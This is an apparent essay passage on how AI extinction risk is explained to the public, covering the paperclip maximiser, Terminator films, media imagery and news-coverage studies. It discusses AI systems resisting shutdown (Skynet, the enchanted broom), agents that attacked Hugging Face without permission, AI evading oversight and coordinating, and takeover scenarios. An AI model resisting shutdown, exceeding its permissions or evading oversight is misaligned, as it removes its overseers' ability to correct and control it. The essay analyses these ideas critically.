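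Nicholas Carr's essay *Is AI the Paperclip?* casts AI as the paperclip and the people racing to build it as the maximiser. Rowson (2026) makes a related argument in *AGI*. He writes that our safety depends on teaching AI to choose the right goals, "but we have ..." by trying to build artificial general intelligence at all.

The comparison between company and machine is good up to a point. A firm can measure profit much more easily than the harm it does to strangers, so a manager who raises profit by harming them will often get promoted. A factory can poison a river without anyone inside it wishing harm to the people downstream, since hundreds of decent employees doing their jobs can produce a result that none of them would choose. Whatever they sell, companies also tend to seek money, political influence and their own survival, which is close to what Bostrom meant by instrumental convergence.

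But a company needs living customers. Bostrom's machine doesn't need them once it can get steel without paying, because its goal is paperclips rather than profit. *Universal Paperclips* shows this change. The game is about a ruthless business until the player releases the HypnoDrones, when prices and sales disappear from the screen and the player is no longer running a business.

A company also depends on people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September 2026. It has rivals, it can lose in court, and a legislature can use taxes and fines to change what is profitable for it. The maximiser is frightening because the story removes these restraints, which often fail but have kept even the worst companies well short of taking everything.

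In *AI and the paperclip problem*, the economist Joshua Gans argued that a paperclip apocalypse requires some important assumptions. Suppose the paperclip AI can gain great power only by creating another AI that specialises in gaining power. The new AI might keep the resources for its own purposes, much as a hired manager may run a firm for his own benefit. The paperclip AI would then face the same control problem that people face with it, and if it were clever enough to see this, it might decide not to build the new AI. In Lantz's game, the player ignores this danger and ends up facing the Drifters. Gans's argument fails, though, if the paperclip AI can increase its own abilities while keeping its goal, or can solve the control problem that people have not.

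The comparison works as a criticism of companies, but less well as a reason to dismiss the danger from AI, which is how Chiang used it. Explaining why people in Silicon Valley find a story believable doesn't show whether the story is true. And if Chiang is right about technology companies, it is not reassuring that they are the ones building AI. His other arguments are about machines and have to be judged separately. He told National Geographic that he did not find the case for AI wiping out humanity "plausible in the slightest", and Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes Chiang's doubts that programs could go on designing better versions of themselves without end.

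### Paperclips in the news, September 2026

When extinction warnings filled the news in September 2026, journalists needed a way to explain how AI could kill everyone. The people giving the warnings offered little help. Coxon wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", but the paperclip maximiser was already available as an example.

Bostrom's lesson was that a capable machine will do terrible things if its makers give it the wrong goal, while Yudkowsky's was that training may give it a goal nobody chose. Neither lesson comes across in the opening of the Associated Press's list of doomsday scenarios, which ran on 23 September as ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). After an unstoppable disease and a nuclear war, the list describes a planet covered in paper clip factories, which AP credits to "one thought experiment". AP leaves out the goal that leads to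 the factories, so they look like an odd third weapon. Further down, AP describes misalignment as AI models acting without authorisation, coordinating with each other or evading oversight, and explains that no malice is involved. That is closer to what worries researchers, although it leaves out the goals that might produce this behaviour. The list travelled widely, and a week later it appeared on a site for people who handle insurance claims, as Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026).

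Bostrom's lesson is easier to recognise in IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026), published on 12 September. The word "designed" attributes the goal to the AI's makers, and the line under the headline says that an AI "doesn't have to be evil" to destroy us. The article leaves out Yudkowsky's machine, which nobody designed to make anything like paperclips. Above the article is a stock image of a robot army, with a caption asking whether the rule of "the robot overlords" could really be traced back to stationery. The image suggests a hostile enemy, although the article's main point is that the danger needs no malice.

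The BBC released a video on 20 September called *Could AI actually wipe out humanity?* In *인류가 'AI' 때문에 멸종한다면... 구체적인 멸종 이유 3가지*, an article for the Korean news site Wikitree, Chae Seok-won (채, 2026) reports that experts see three main routes to extinction: attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons, and an accident in which an AI fixed on some irrelevant goal sweeps people aside. The paperclips illustrate the accident. Chae's account preserves more of the argument than the other two accounts. It explains that the machine is indifferent to people, and that telling a superintelligence precisely what we want may be harder than building one. Chae also quotes Bostrom's more general claim that almost any goal would lead to this outcome if it includes no concern for humans. That claim covers both badly chosen goals and goals that arise by accident in training, though the article doesn't distinguish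 between them.

The list of three routes mixes two methods with a motive. A paperclip maximiser that wanted people out of the way could attack the power grid or release a virus. The Korean article illustrates biological weapons with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which an AI kills most people because only they could block its goals. The article notes that the AI acts from calculation, not hatred. The paperclip argument uses the same reasoning, but a reader who finds the third route far-fetched and the second frightening may not notice this.

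### An order, a literal mind, a factory

Some popular retellings present the machine's goal as a customer's order. In an explainer carried by the Oman Observer, you "ask a machine" for as many paper clips as possible and it gets carried away. In The Week's *AI*, somebody has "instructed" it. These retellings are fairly close to Bostrom's version, since he did write about programmers who choose the wrong goal. But he meant the machine's top goal, which governs everything else it does. A request typed into a chatbot doesn't have that role, because the chatbot will take another request a minute later. Readers who think the danger lies in careless requests will think that better wording removes it.

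Another misreading is that the machine is too literal to understand what people mean. Writers on AI risk have encouraged it. Chen's 2014 article, reporting Bostrom's views, described an agent that "lacks common sense". The journalist Tom Chivers told The Week that such an AI would deliver the result you asked for, "but not in the way you wanted". The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* is more careful. It gives the example of a program told to filter out spam. People would understand that the order includes an unspoken "and don't kill everyone", but the AI might not. The guide adds that even an AI that did understand this would have no motive to respect it, since "its motivation is its programming, not what the programming should have been".

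People who treat the story as a forecast argue about whether the factories could be built. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, lists five scenarios roughly from least to most probable and puts paperclips second. He accurately describes the thought experiment as "the perfect execution of improperly specified objectives", but objects that turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission. He adds that there would be a public outcry, interest groups would go to court and activists would block the bulldozers.

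Taken literally, Walsh's objection about planning permission misses the point, because a machine willing to kill everyone would not wait for the council's decision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without permission. But Walsh's serious point, that the story "confuses intelligence with power", challenges the premise the story does least to support. Many obstacles cannot be removed by cleverness alone. Hugging Face, for example, locked the agents out within days. The objection would be stronger without the planning permission, which makes it easy for the other side to dismiss.

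Another complaint is that the image is out of date. Brown (2026), in *Screaming in a windowless van*, relays the view of a blogger called Sam that the maximiser is a picture of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. People choose the reward, here the number of paperclips, but the program works out its own way of earning it. Brown argues that the people who run AI companies got their fears from bad science fiction and from methods that were standard before large language models. But developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models too, which weakens the objection.

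### Does it make the danger sound silly?

Quartz explained the paperclip maximiser in *The humble office-supply item that can explain humanity's imminent doom* (2018). Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) began with Bostrom explaining how AIs could destroy the human race by producing too many paper clips, and then had to assure readers, "It's not a joke." In an AP story, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissed the doomsday arguments as science fiction that appeals to "a certain childish style of thinking", a charge that the paperclip example makes easy to believe.

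The LessWrong Wiki explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build a machine for making as many of them as possible, and because they arouse little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. If Bostrom had chosen a machine for winning wars, readers would have blamed the war. If he had chosen one for curing cancer, some would have sympathised with the machine, and others would have argued about how many deaths a cure is worth. With paperclips, readers can blame only the combination of great ability and a goal that takes no account of people.

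The Week offers a replacement for the paperclip story that it calls more plausible, in which an AI told to solve climate change decides that the fastest way to stop emissions is to kill everyone. This version sounds less silly, but the lesson is different because killing people accomplishes the task, and the reader may even feel that humanity deserved it. In the paperclip story, people would die even if they had never harmed anything.

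The choice of paperclips invites misunderstanding as well as jokes. The example was meant to challenge the assumption that a very intelligent machine would have sensible goals, but some readers object to it by restating that assumption. One commenter on the Oxford University Press blog called the example nonsensical because making paperclips "is not even a remotely intelligent goal". The image works well in a lecture, where there is time to answer this objection, but poorly in headlines, where most people now come across it.

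### What communicators use instead

Even Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), no longer opens with paperclips. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) begins with the leading AI companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a human can do. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, explains the danger without any image. He said in September 2026 that an AI's main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give it, and that on the way it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Fortune). This is a brief description of instrumental convergence, with no paperclip factory for people to ridicule. But anyone who misses the word "subgoals" could easily take "want to get rid of people" to mean that the AI hates them.

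King Midas is an older picture of a badly specified goal. He asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, uses the myth for an AI that ruthlessly carries out a poorly thought-out prompt. The story is well known and isn't technical. But the god who granted the wish tells Midas how to wash it away in a river, and nothing resists the change, so the myth lacks the part of the argument that makes a mistake permanent. UnHerd uses a better example, the enchanted broom from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. A broom that must fill a cauldron has a reason to stop anyone from destroying it or giving it another task, because the cauldron would then stay empty. Both stories still depend on a foolish wish, so neither conveys Yudkowsky's lesson.

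The phrase "grown, not built" is a true and surprising description of how developers make AI systems, and it suggests how one could end up with a goal that nobody gave it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, used a similar phrase, "Grown, Not Crafted", as a chapter title in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The word "grown" isn't frightening on its own, because people grow harmless things too. It may also make AI sound like a force of nature, even though companies choose the data, the rewards and the release date.

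OpenAI's chief scientist has spoken of an "alien mind", and The Conversation's guide similarly warns that we cannot expect an AI to interpret things as we would. The comparison quickly corrects the idea of a superintelligence as a clever maths nerd. But people usually imagine aliens as invaders from elsewhere, whereas identifiable companies build these systems and train them on human writing. Calling AI a mind at all also goes against the advice in *AI can't really "go rogue"*, an October 2026 Columbia Journalism Review column on how journalists can avoid exaggerating the humanity of machines.

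The gorilla comparison, which Stuart Russell made popular, doesn't involve a goal. Gorillas are stronger than we are, but their survival depends on our decisions because we are more intelligent. The comparison rests on something that has happened, and it draws attention to power, which the paperclip story takes for granted. But it gives no reason to think that AI would treat us badly, and some people work hard to save gorillas. The Korean article quotes Russell's version with chimpanzees, who would struggle to say how humans would drive them extinct because they don't understand what we do. That is a fair explanation of why the warnings contain so little detail, but it also makes them very hard to check. Walsh, who compares the argument to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war, calls it an "annoying catch-22".

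Writers usually use ants to convey indifference. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists version, construction workers destroy ant colonies without hating ants, because they are more powerful and have other plans for the ground. A superintelligence would not need "a Terminator-like body" to do the same to us, since it could act through any electronic device within reach. The comparison is easy to grasp because most people have stepped on an ant and thought nothing of it. But builders have been destroying colonies for thousands of years, and there are still plenty of ants. To explain extinction, the comparison needs something that builders don't have, such as a use for every patch of ground on Earth, which the paperclip maximiser does have, silly as it sounds.

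## The Terminator picture and what is wrong with it

The Terminator needs much less explaining than the paperclip maximiser. Most people recognise the robot's metal skull and red eyes, even if they have not seen the films. Probably fewer know what Skynet does or why, and the dispute over whether the films mislead people is largely about those details.

### What happens in the films

In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the year 2029 explains how the war began. The American military built Skynet, a network of defence computers, and trusted it to run everything. Skynet became intelligent, concluded that people on both sides were a danger to it, and started a nuclear war. By 2029 the human resistance has beaten Skynet, which as a last resort sends a robot disguised as a man back to 1984 to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born.

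*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains Skynet's history. Computers fly uncrewed American bombers perfectly, so the government puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence and switches it on in August 1997. Skynet learns faster and faster, and after 25 days becomes self-aware. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

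Stories about creations that turn on their makers are much older. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student abandons the living creature he has made, and it kills those he loves after people keep driving it away. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", factory-made workers kill every human but one. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, call Skynet a classic example of the Pandora's box frame and trace Hollywood's version of the story to HAL 9000, the ship's computer that murders astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

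The motives in these stories differ. Frankenstein's creature wants revenge, and Čapek's robots want to be masters. Skynet wants to avoid being switched off.

### What researchers objected to in 2019

When *Terminator: Dark Fate* opened in 2019, BBC News' *Why Terminator* collected complaints about the series from AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, said the films were "really not coherent" with how people build AI systems. That is slightly unfair to *Terminator 2*, in which the robot describes its own brain as a neural-net processor. Bengio also thought that superintelligence was very far off and perhaps impossible, and that the best systems at the time could not have controlled a mouse's body.

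Edward Grefenstette of Facebook dismissed the idea of an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, thought "computers and statistics" would be a better name for much of what people called AI. The BBC compared the *Terminator* films to *Jaws*, which gave many people a fear of sharks that the science didn't support.

Much of this was about what AI could do in 2019 and is now out of date. Grefenstette was calm because progress still came in very specific skills within controlled settings, a description that no longer fits programs that write most of an AI company's code. Bengio's view changed too. In 2024 he told a New York Times columnist, quoted in *Apocalypse Now?* (Kurtz, 2025), that he had trouble sleeping. He was worried that an AI would engineer a lethal pathogen to eliminate humanity, a scenario as bad as any in the films but without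 robots.

Other objections, which do not depend on the date, are that the machine in the films hates people, becomes conscious, fights with metal bodies and can be defeated by people. In 2022 a writer called skluug replied that the comparison with *Terminator* is basically accurate and that advocates should stop disowning it. The reply appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. On this view, the films and the researchers share the two ideas that matter: machines may become more powerful than people, and they may want different things from people.

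### Which features mislead

Critics most often complain that the machines in these films hate humanity, and skluug's reply on this point is largely right. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, said on a podcast in 2021 that the robots in such films come to loathe humanity. The podcaster Sam Harris had told Eliezer Yudkowsky much the same in 2018, and called the fear of spontaneously malicious machines a cartoon. skluug found no hatred in the dialogue. Skynet attacks because people might destroy it, and in the second film they are already trying to. skluug therefore presents the plot as a case of instrumental convergence.

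That goes slightly too far, because in that argument survival is only a means to some other goal. The films never give Skynet another goal, so it seems to value survival for its own sake. HAL 9000, which skluug also mentions, is a better example because it kills the crew to protect its mission. Skynet strikes only after its operators try to shut it down, so viewers might conclude that a machine left alone would be harmless, but the paperclip maximiser would kill people who had never threatened it.

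The robot also looks malicious, regardless of how it is written. Its skull seems to grin, its eyes glow, and the first two films both open with machines crushing human skulls. Someone who has seen only a still from one of the films could reasonably think the robot hates people.

The critics are right about consciousness. In the films, everything goes wrong when Skynet becomes self-aware, but none of the four premises of the paperclip argument requires a machine to be aware of anything. Viewers who expect an awakening may feel safe until one happens. A more limited kind of self-awareness does matter. A program can, without having feelings, have accurate information about its own situation, for instance that people are testing it and can stop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had some of this information, since they expected a grader to check their work.

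Metal bodies are misleading too, although the films rely on them less than people remember. Skynet is a computer network, and it kills most of its victims with missiles before it uses robots to hunt the survivors. Bengio's remark about the mouse was therefore a weak objection even in 2019, because a program that controls missiles, or can persuade a laboratory to make a virus, doesn't need a robot body. But posters and news articles show the robot. People who picture the danger that way may look for it in robotics laboratories rather than in data centres, and may assume that it can't arrive until robots are much better.

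The worst mistake is that people can win the war. A machine far cleverer than people would hardly leave them three decades to organise, or send human-shaped soldiers to fight them one at a time. skluug concedes this in the reply, suggesting that a hopeless war would have made a poor film and that the real danger is, if anything, worse. That is a good answer to people who call *Terminator* alarmist, but it also means the film is a poor guide to what could be done. If ordinary people can still win after the machines attack, preventing the attack seems less urgent.

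The films do better than the paperclip story in one respect, because they explain how the machine gets decisive power instead of assuming it. The government gives Skynet control of the missiles because the computers have worked well so far, much as the owners come to trust the machine in *Universal Paperclips*. This is a believable way for a machine to become dangerous without being a genius.

Researchers disagree about how well the rest of the plot fits. Skynet's 25 days resemble the sudden leap to superintelligence that Bostrom thought possible in 2003. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described two slower disasters. In one, people gradually lose control to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure. In the other, AI systems seek influence and eventually stop obeying. The journalist Dylan Matthews used both in a Vox article to argue that an AI disaster would be unlike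 *Terminator*. In a comment that skluug quotes, Christiano replied that Matthews had misunderstood the second scenario, which he thought was closer to *Terminator* than the article suggested. By "influence" he had meant control of resources in general, including armies.

skluug suspects that advocates reject the comparison mainly because they don't want to sound crazy, and considers this dishonest as well as unwise. The films could even help. The philosopher Toby Ord has credited *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films of 1998, with building political support for tracking asteroids. But Ord also pointed out that people had recently seen a comet hit Jupiter. The asteroid films dramatised something that had just happened to another planet, and in 2022 AI had no comparable event.

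### How often the robot appears in the news

Scientists who dislike the Terminator picture of AI tend to blame journalists for spreading it. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that many computer scientists complain in private about negative coverage that focuses too much on "killer robots". Researchers coined the phrase "Terminator Syndrome" for the belief that such coverage, and Terminator images in particular, cause public fear of AI. They worried that scientists who hold this belief may stop talking to journalists and the public.

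To test the claim that news coverage of AI was negative, they used Google's software to score the emotional tone of articles from 1956 to 2018, and found no support for it. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* found a similar pattern in coverage of AI in health, where it counted 78 positive articles among 90 newspaper pieces. But a tone score addresses only half of the complaint. The software scores text and not images such as film stills, and a cheerful article about a medical program may have a picture of a robot at the top.

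In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from six German national newspapers and magazines. They compared images from 2019 with images from the year beginning in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Three coders recorded what each image showed, and could record several objects per image.

People were the most common subject in both periods, making up 44 percent of the objects in 2019 and 45 percent later. Robots fell from 16 percent to 7 percent, while computers rose from 9 percent to 13 percent. Only 8 percent of the articles about generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures, showed a robot. Editors mostly used robots for articles about reinforcement learning, which engineers often apply to robots, or as a symbol in articles about AI in general.

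In 2019, the six papers' 150 images included about 35 robots, so at most about one image in four contained a robot. After ChatGPT, there were 67 robots in 668 images, or at most one in ten. The share fell by more than half, but the number of robots nearly doubled because the papers published so many more illustrated articles about AI. Of the robots, 97 percent were humanoid.

The sample also shows journalism in a favourable light because it consists of serious national titles. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues chose these partly because tabloids had few illustrated articles about AI, and they caution that the results may not apply to other media or countries. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, got a different result when they used software to sort pictures from AITopics, a website that collects news about AI. Robots were the most common type of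 picture, and became more common between 2015 and 2019. The German decline came after that period, and AITopics draws on a different mix of publications, so both findings can be true. Zhai and colleagues also identified three visual frames, including sensationalism, which used colours and symbols to provoke an emotional reaction.

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher then at the University of Bath, told BBC News that journalists should show the cubicles of the people who develop AI. The German papers came fairly close to this. About a fifth of the people they pictured in a professional role were scientists, and nearly as many were managers. The BBC, however, included pictures from the films in its article about the harm done by film stills, and ended the article by asking whether readers would have clicked without a killer robot.

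Image generators may keep robots in pictures of AI. When a journalist for the Reuters Institute asked ChatGPT for a picture of recent developments in AI, it produced a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens. Developers train such programs on existing pictures, including decades of stock images that have changed much less than the technology.

### What people take from the films

Many Americans get their ideas about AI from entertainment. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. When asked where they got information about AI, 560 chose entertainment and 572 chose the news. More than a third gave an answer such as "robot" or "android" when asked for one word to describe AI.

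The survey asked people to rate 15 films, series and games. *Terminator* had the largest share of respondents who called its portrayal of AI negative. Nearly half also called the portrayal unrealistic, so respondents did not necessarily believe the films.

| Portrayal of AI | Realistic | Unrealistic | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminator* series | 35.1% | 48.5% | 16.1% | 34.7% |
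| *The Matrix* | 29.3% | 51.3% | 18.2% | 24.6% |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 43.8% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 19.0% |
| *Her* | 54.2% | 30.5% | 28.7% | 14.3% |
| *Black Mirror* | 56.9% | 28.5% | 26.4% | 26.0% |

The other respondents were unsure or, on the second question, saw a mix of positive and negative. More people found HAL realistic than found Skynet realistic, which seems sensible.

Before the survey, Nader and colleagues showed clips from *Terminator 2* to small groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. Only one participant thought that a doomsday like Skynet's was realistic, but this person expected it to come from an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way", which would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. This correction to the film is close to the popular version of the paperclip maximiser.

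The survey results give little support to the idea that films make people fear a takeover. Only 228 respondents thought that AI could take over the world, compared with 624 who thought it could replace human jobs. People who got their information from entertainment were no more likely than others to expect a takeover.

Nader and colleagues did report that 24 percent of people who thought entertainment depicted AI realistically said AI could take over the world, compared with 19 percent of those who thought it did not. They called this difference statistically significant, but with the published group sizes of 455 and 175, chance could easily produce a gap that large.

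The gaps on present harms were larger. People who found the portrayals realistic were less likely to say that AI could replace jobs (54 percent against 69) or carry out surveillance (45 percent against 59). They were also more optimistic about AI's future, the opposite of what one would expect if believing the films mainly made people afraid. The survey doesn't show what caused these differences. Entertainment includes Wall-E and R2-D2 as well as Skynet, and optimists may prefer to believe in friendly robots. The survey was also done before most people had used a chatbot.

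Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked for a subtler influence by interviewing 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. They interviewed half before ChatGPT came out and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked what would probably happen.

*Terminator* was the first picture of a bad future for many of the students. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Such students had picked up the story from jokes, conversations and the internet.

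Few of the students took the films as forecasts. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic, while most thought it exaggerated real problems. They tended to put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. They found good futures harder to imagine, and described dishwashing robots or voice-controlled houses, which are not very different from what exists now. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that the films limit what people can imagine more than they determine what people expect. The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own experience, and talked more about misinformation and jobs.

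A film can also make a danger easier to dismiss. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a science fiction plot, and a few of their students had become more positive about AI in reaction to the films' gloom. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* describes a participant in a British health discussion group who had first heard of AI through Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and had taken it to belong to "a fantasy world". This is a problem for skluug's advice to embrace the comparison, because telling such a person that AI risk is like *Terminator* might only confirm their impression that it is made up.

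An experiment can isolate the effect of a picture in a way that interviews and surveys cannot. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil (2021) had a national sample of Americans read text that presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. The text came with a picture of a virtual assistant, a personal robot or a menacing AI from a film, or with no picture. The text changed support for AI, but the pictures on their own did not.

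The pictures may have mattered in combination with the text. According to a later article by Brewer and colleagues, support was lowest among people who got the Pandora's box message with a menacing picture, and highest among those who got the progress message with a friendly one. So a picture of a robot may strengthen an extinction warning but do little harm above an article about a new medical program. The experiment measured opinion after a single exposure, so it could not test the effect of seeing the same robot for decades.

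Watching a lot of science fiction doesn't seem to turn people against AI in general either. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,035 Americans, found that science fiction viewers were more supportive of art made by AI, and also more likely to think that image generators would take jobs. Perhaps people who enjoy stories about technology also enjoy the technology, without being naive about it.

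### Terminators in the weapons debate

Military officials use the films too. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) collects examples from the United States. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". He asked what would happen when a machine with AI could kill, and how anyone would know what was in its mind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the country should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines turned out to make decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

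Selva's worry is close to the plot of the films, but Work's departs from it. In the films, Skynet obeys no country, and the disaster follows from the American military's decision to take people out of the chain of command. That is a reason to keep people in charge of weapons. Work asks about Terminators that obey a rival, which is a reason to hurry, since nobody wants to be the side without them. Reynolds warns that this kind of talk can make faster weapons development look like the way to safety.

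The article's main complaint is that the image of the robot obscures military AI that already exists. Its examples include Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing large amounts of military data with AI, and Palantir's software, which the company said in 2023 was helping Ukraine choose targets. These systems sort information and help people decide whom to attack, so they affect who dies even though they have no bodies and need not be superintelligent. A rule against robots that decide alone to kill would not cover software that recommends a target but leaves the final order to an officer.

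The evidence that the films have this effect is thin. Reynolds's quotations from officials show that they find the comparison useful, but Reynolds does not measure whether anyone paid less attention to targeting software as a result. Some of the quotations point to a different problem. Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that military AI remained "science fiction" to people who had not had a chance to use it, and he wanted them to believe it was real.

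The image can also help people who want limits on autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", a phrase that would mean much less to the public without the films. Bryson, who disliked seeing the Terminator in news about AI, told BBC News that it was good to get people thinking about autonomous weapons, and Lawrence thought the new film might make people consider what future wars would look like.

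The films do contain something close to the systems that worry Reynolds. For its first few weeks, Skynet is an effective defence network that commanders trust. The first two films describe this period only in dialogue, so articles cannot use a still of it as an illustration.

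## How the news covers extinction warnings

In the years before September 2026, extinction was a small part of AI news, and articles about jobs, election lies and privacy were far more common. That September, warnings that AI would kill everyone could seem to dominate the news.

### How much AI news is about extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines which AI dangers the press writes about, using 42,853 English-language articles about AI from news outlets in 27 countries. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release and the extinction warnings of 2023. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, identified 16,312 articles that described a harm AI had done or might do, and summarised each harm.

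Two of the researchers then sorted 1,060 of these harms by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. The researchers started from a list of risks based on government and company policies, and added a category whenever a harm didn't fit. One addition was existential risk, which covered human extinction, loss of control leading to war, and misaligned AI that acts against human interests.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting a harm | Share of all AI articles |
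|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to self-worth | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% | 0.7% |

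An article could fall into several categories. The last column gives each category's share of all 42,853 AI articles. About one in 36 raised an existential risk, which is very little for a subject with such a reputation for alarm, but almost four times the share that covered AI's environmental harms.

Because GPT-4o made mistakes, Allaham and colleagues reported only the categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the cases that human coders found. Even if it missed 30 percent of the existential cases, they would make up only about 10 percent of harm articles. The sample is a bigger problem. The researchers could not retrieve about three quarters of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, and they had none from Latin America or in languages other than English. Their method also gives a front-page story the same weight as one sentence in a business article, and an average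 over nearly three years would hide a month in which extinction warnings were widespread.

Existential risk came up most in Europe and the Middle East, in about 9 percent of harm articles, and least in Africa. In North America it came up in 6.7 percent. The researchers also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets raised existential risk in 9.1 percent of their harm articles and left-leaning outlets in 6.8 percent. The right-leaning share reached 23.1 percent in Oceania, but the sample included very few right-leaning articles from there. Left-leaning outlets raised environmental harm more often, in 2.4 percent of their harm articles compared with 0.7 percent for right-leaning outlets.

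In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers looked more closely at coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time GPT-4o sorted the harms from 12,385 articles into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Its labels matched human coding well on a test sample of 300.

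The countries differed most over economic and environmental harms, which appeared in 44.6 percent of South African articles but only 25.1 percent of Israeli ones. Malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, ranged from 31.1 percent of articles in the United States to 38.6 percent in Australia. Discrimination and toxic content appeared most often in Israeli articles (25.9 percent) and least often in Indian ones (15.5 percent).

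MIT's list includes extinction under system safety and failures, a category that also covers chatbots getting things wrong. About a fifth of the Israeli and American articles fell into this category, a larger share than in the other four countries, but that share is a poor measure of coverage of extinction.

American outlets also meant different things by "AI safety". Right-leaning outlets focused on AI that might annihilate humankind or escape human control, while left-leaning outlets focused on unreliable AI, such as a ChatGPT whose guardrails break easily. Allaham and colleagues gave examples of this difference but did not count them, and only about 460 of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets. If the pattern is real, two people could read the same number of articles about AI safety and worry about different things.

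Both studies found that extinction was far from the main concern in AI news. But they used the same news database and covered the same 34 months, so one doesn't independently confirm the other.

### Industry sources and alarming headlines

Research mostly contradicts the complaint that AI news is relentlessly alarming. The Reuters Institute's review of this research concludes that coverage is generally positive, led by industry sources and often uncritical. In a British study from 2018, nearly 60 percent of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Canadian researchers found that the country's press treated AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics. A review of 30 studies found that coverage was largely positive about AI and emphasised economics.

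Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in her Freethink essay *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Only 13 percent of those headlines were about positive uses of AI. She also quotes a headline from that year: "Humans Could Go Extinct When Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator!"

Much of this conflict comes from comparing different things. Most of the research in the Reuters Institute's review predates the boom in coverage that followed ChatGPT, while the British headlines come from the first months of that boom. A headline can also be gloomier than the article below it.

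Some articles also attract more readers than others. In 2023 a Guardian journalist said that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. The investor Ian Hogarth said that his essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out. These are anecdotes, but they suggest how articles about extinction could be a small share of coverage and still make up a much larger share of what people remember.

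Coverage can also be both alarming and led by industry. AI companies employ many of the people who issue extinction warnings. A reporter who repeats a company's claim that its program will cure diseases, and later a researcher's claim that the program may kill everyone, makes the mistake both times of taking the industry's word for what its technology can do. The Reuters Institute complained about this practice.

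### The warnings of 2014 and 2023

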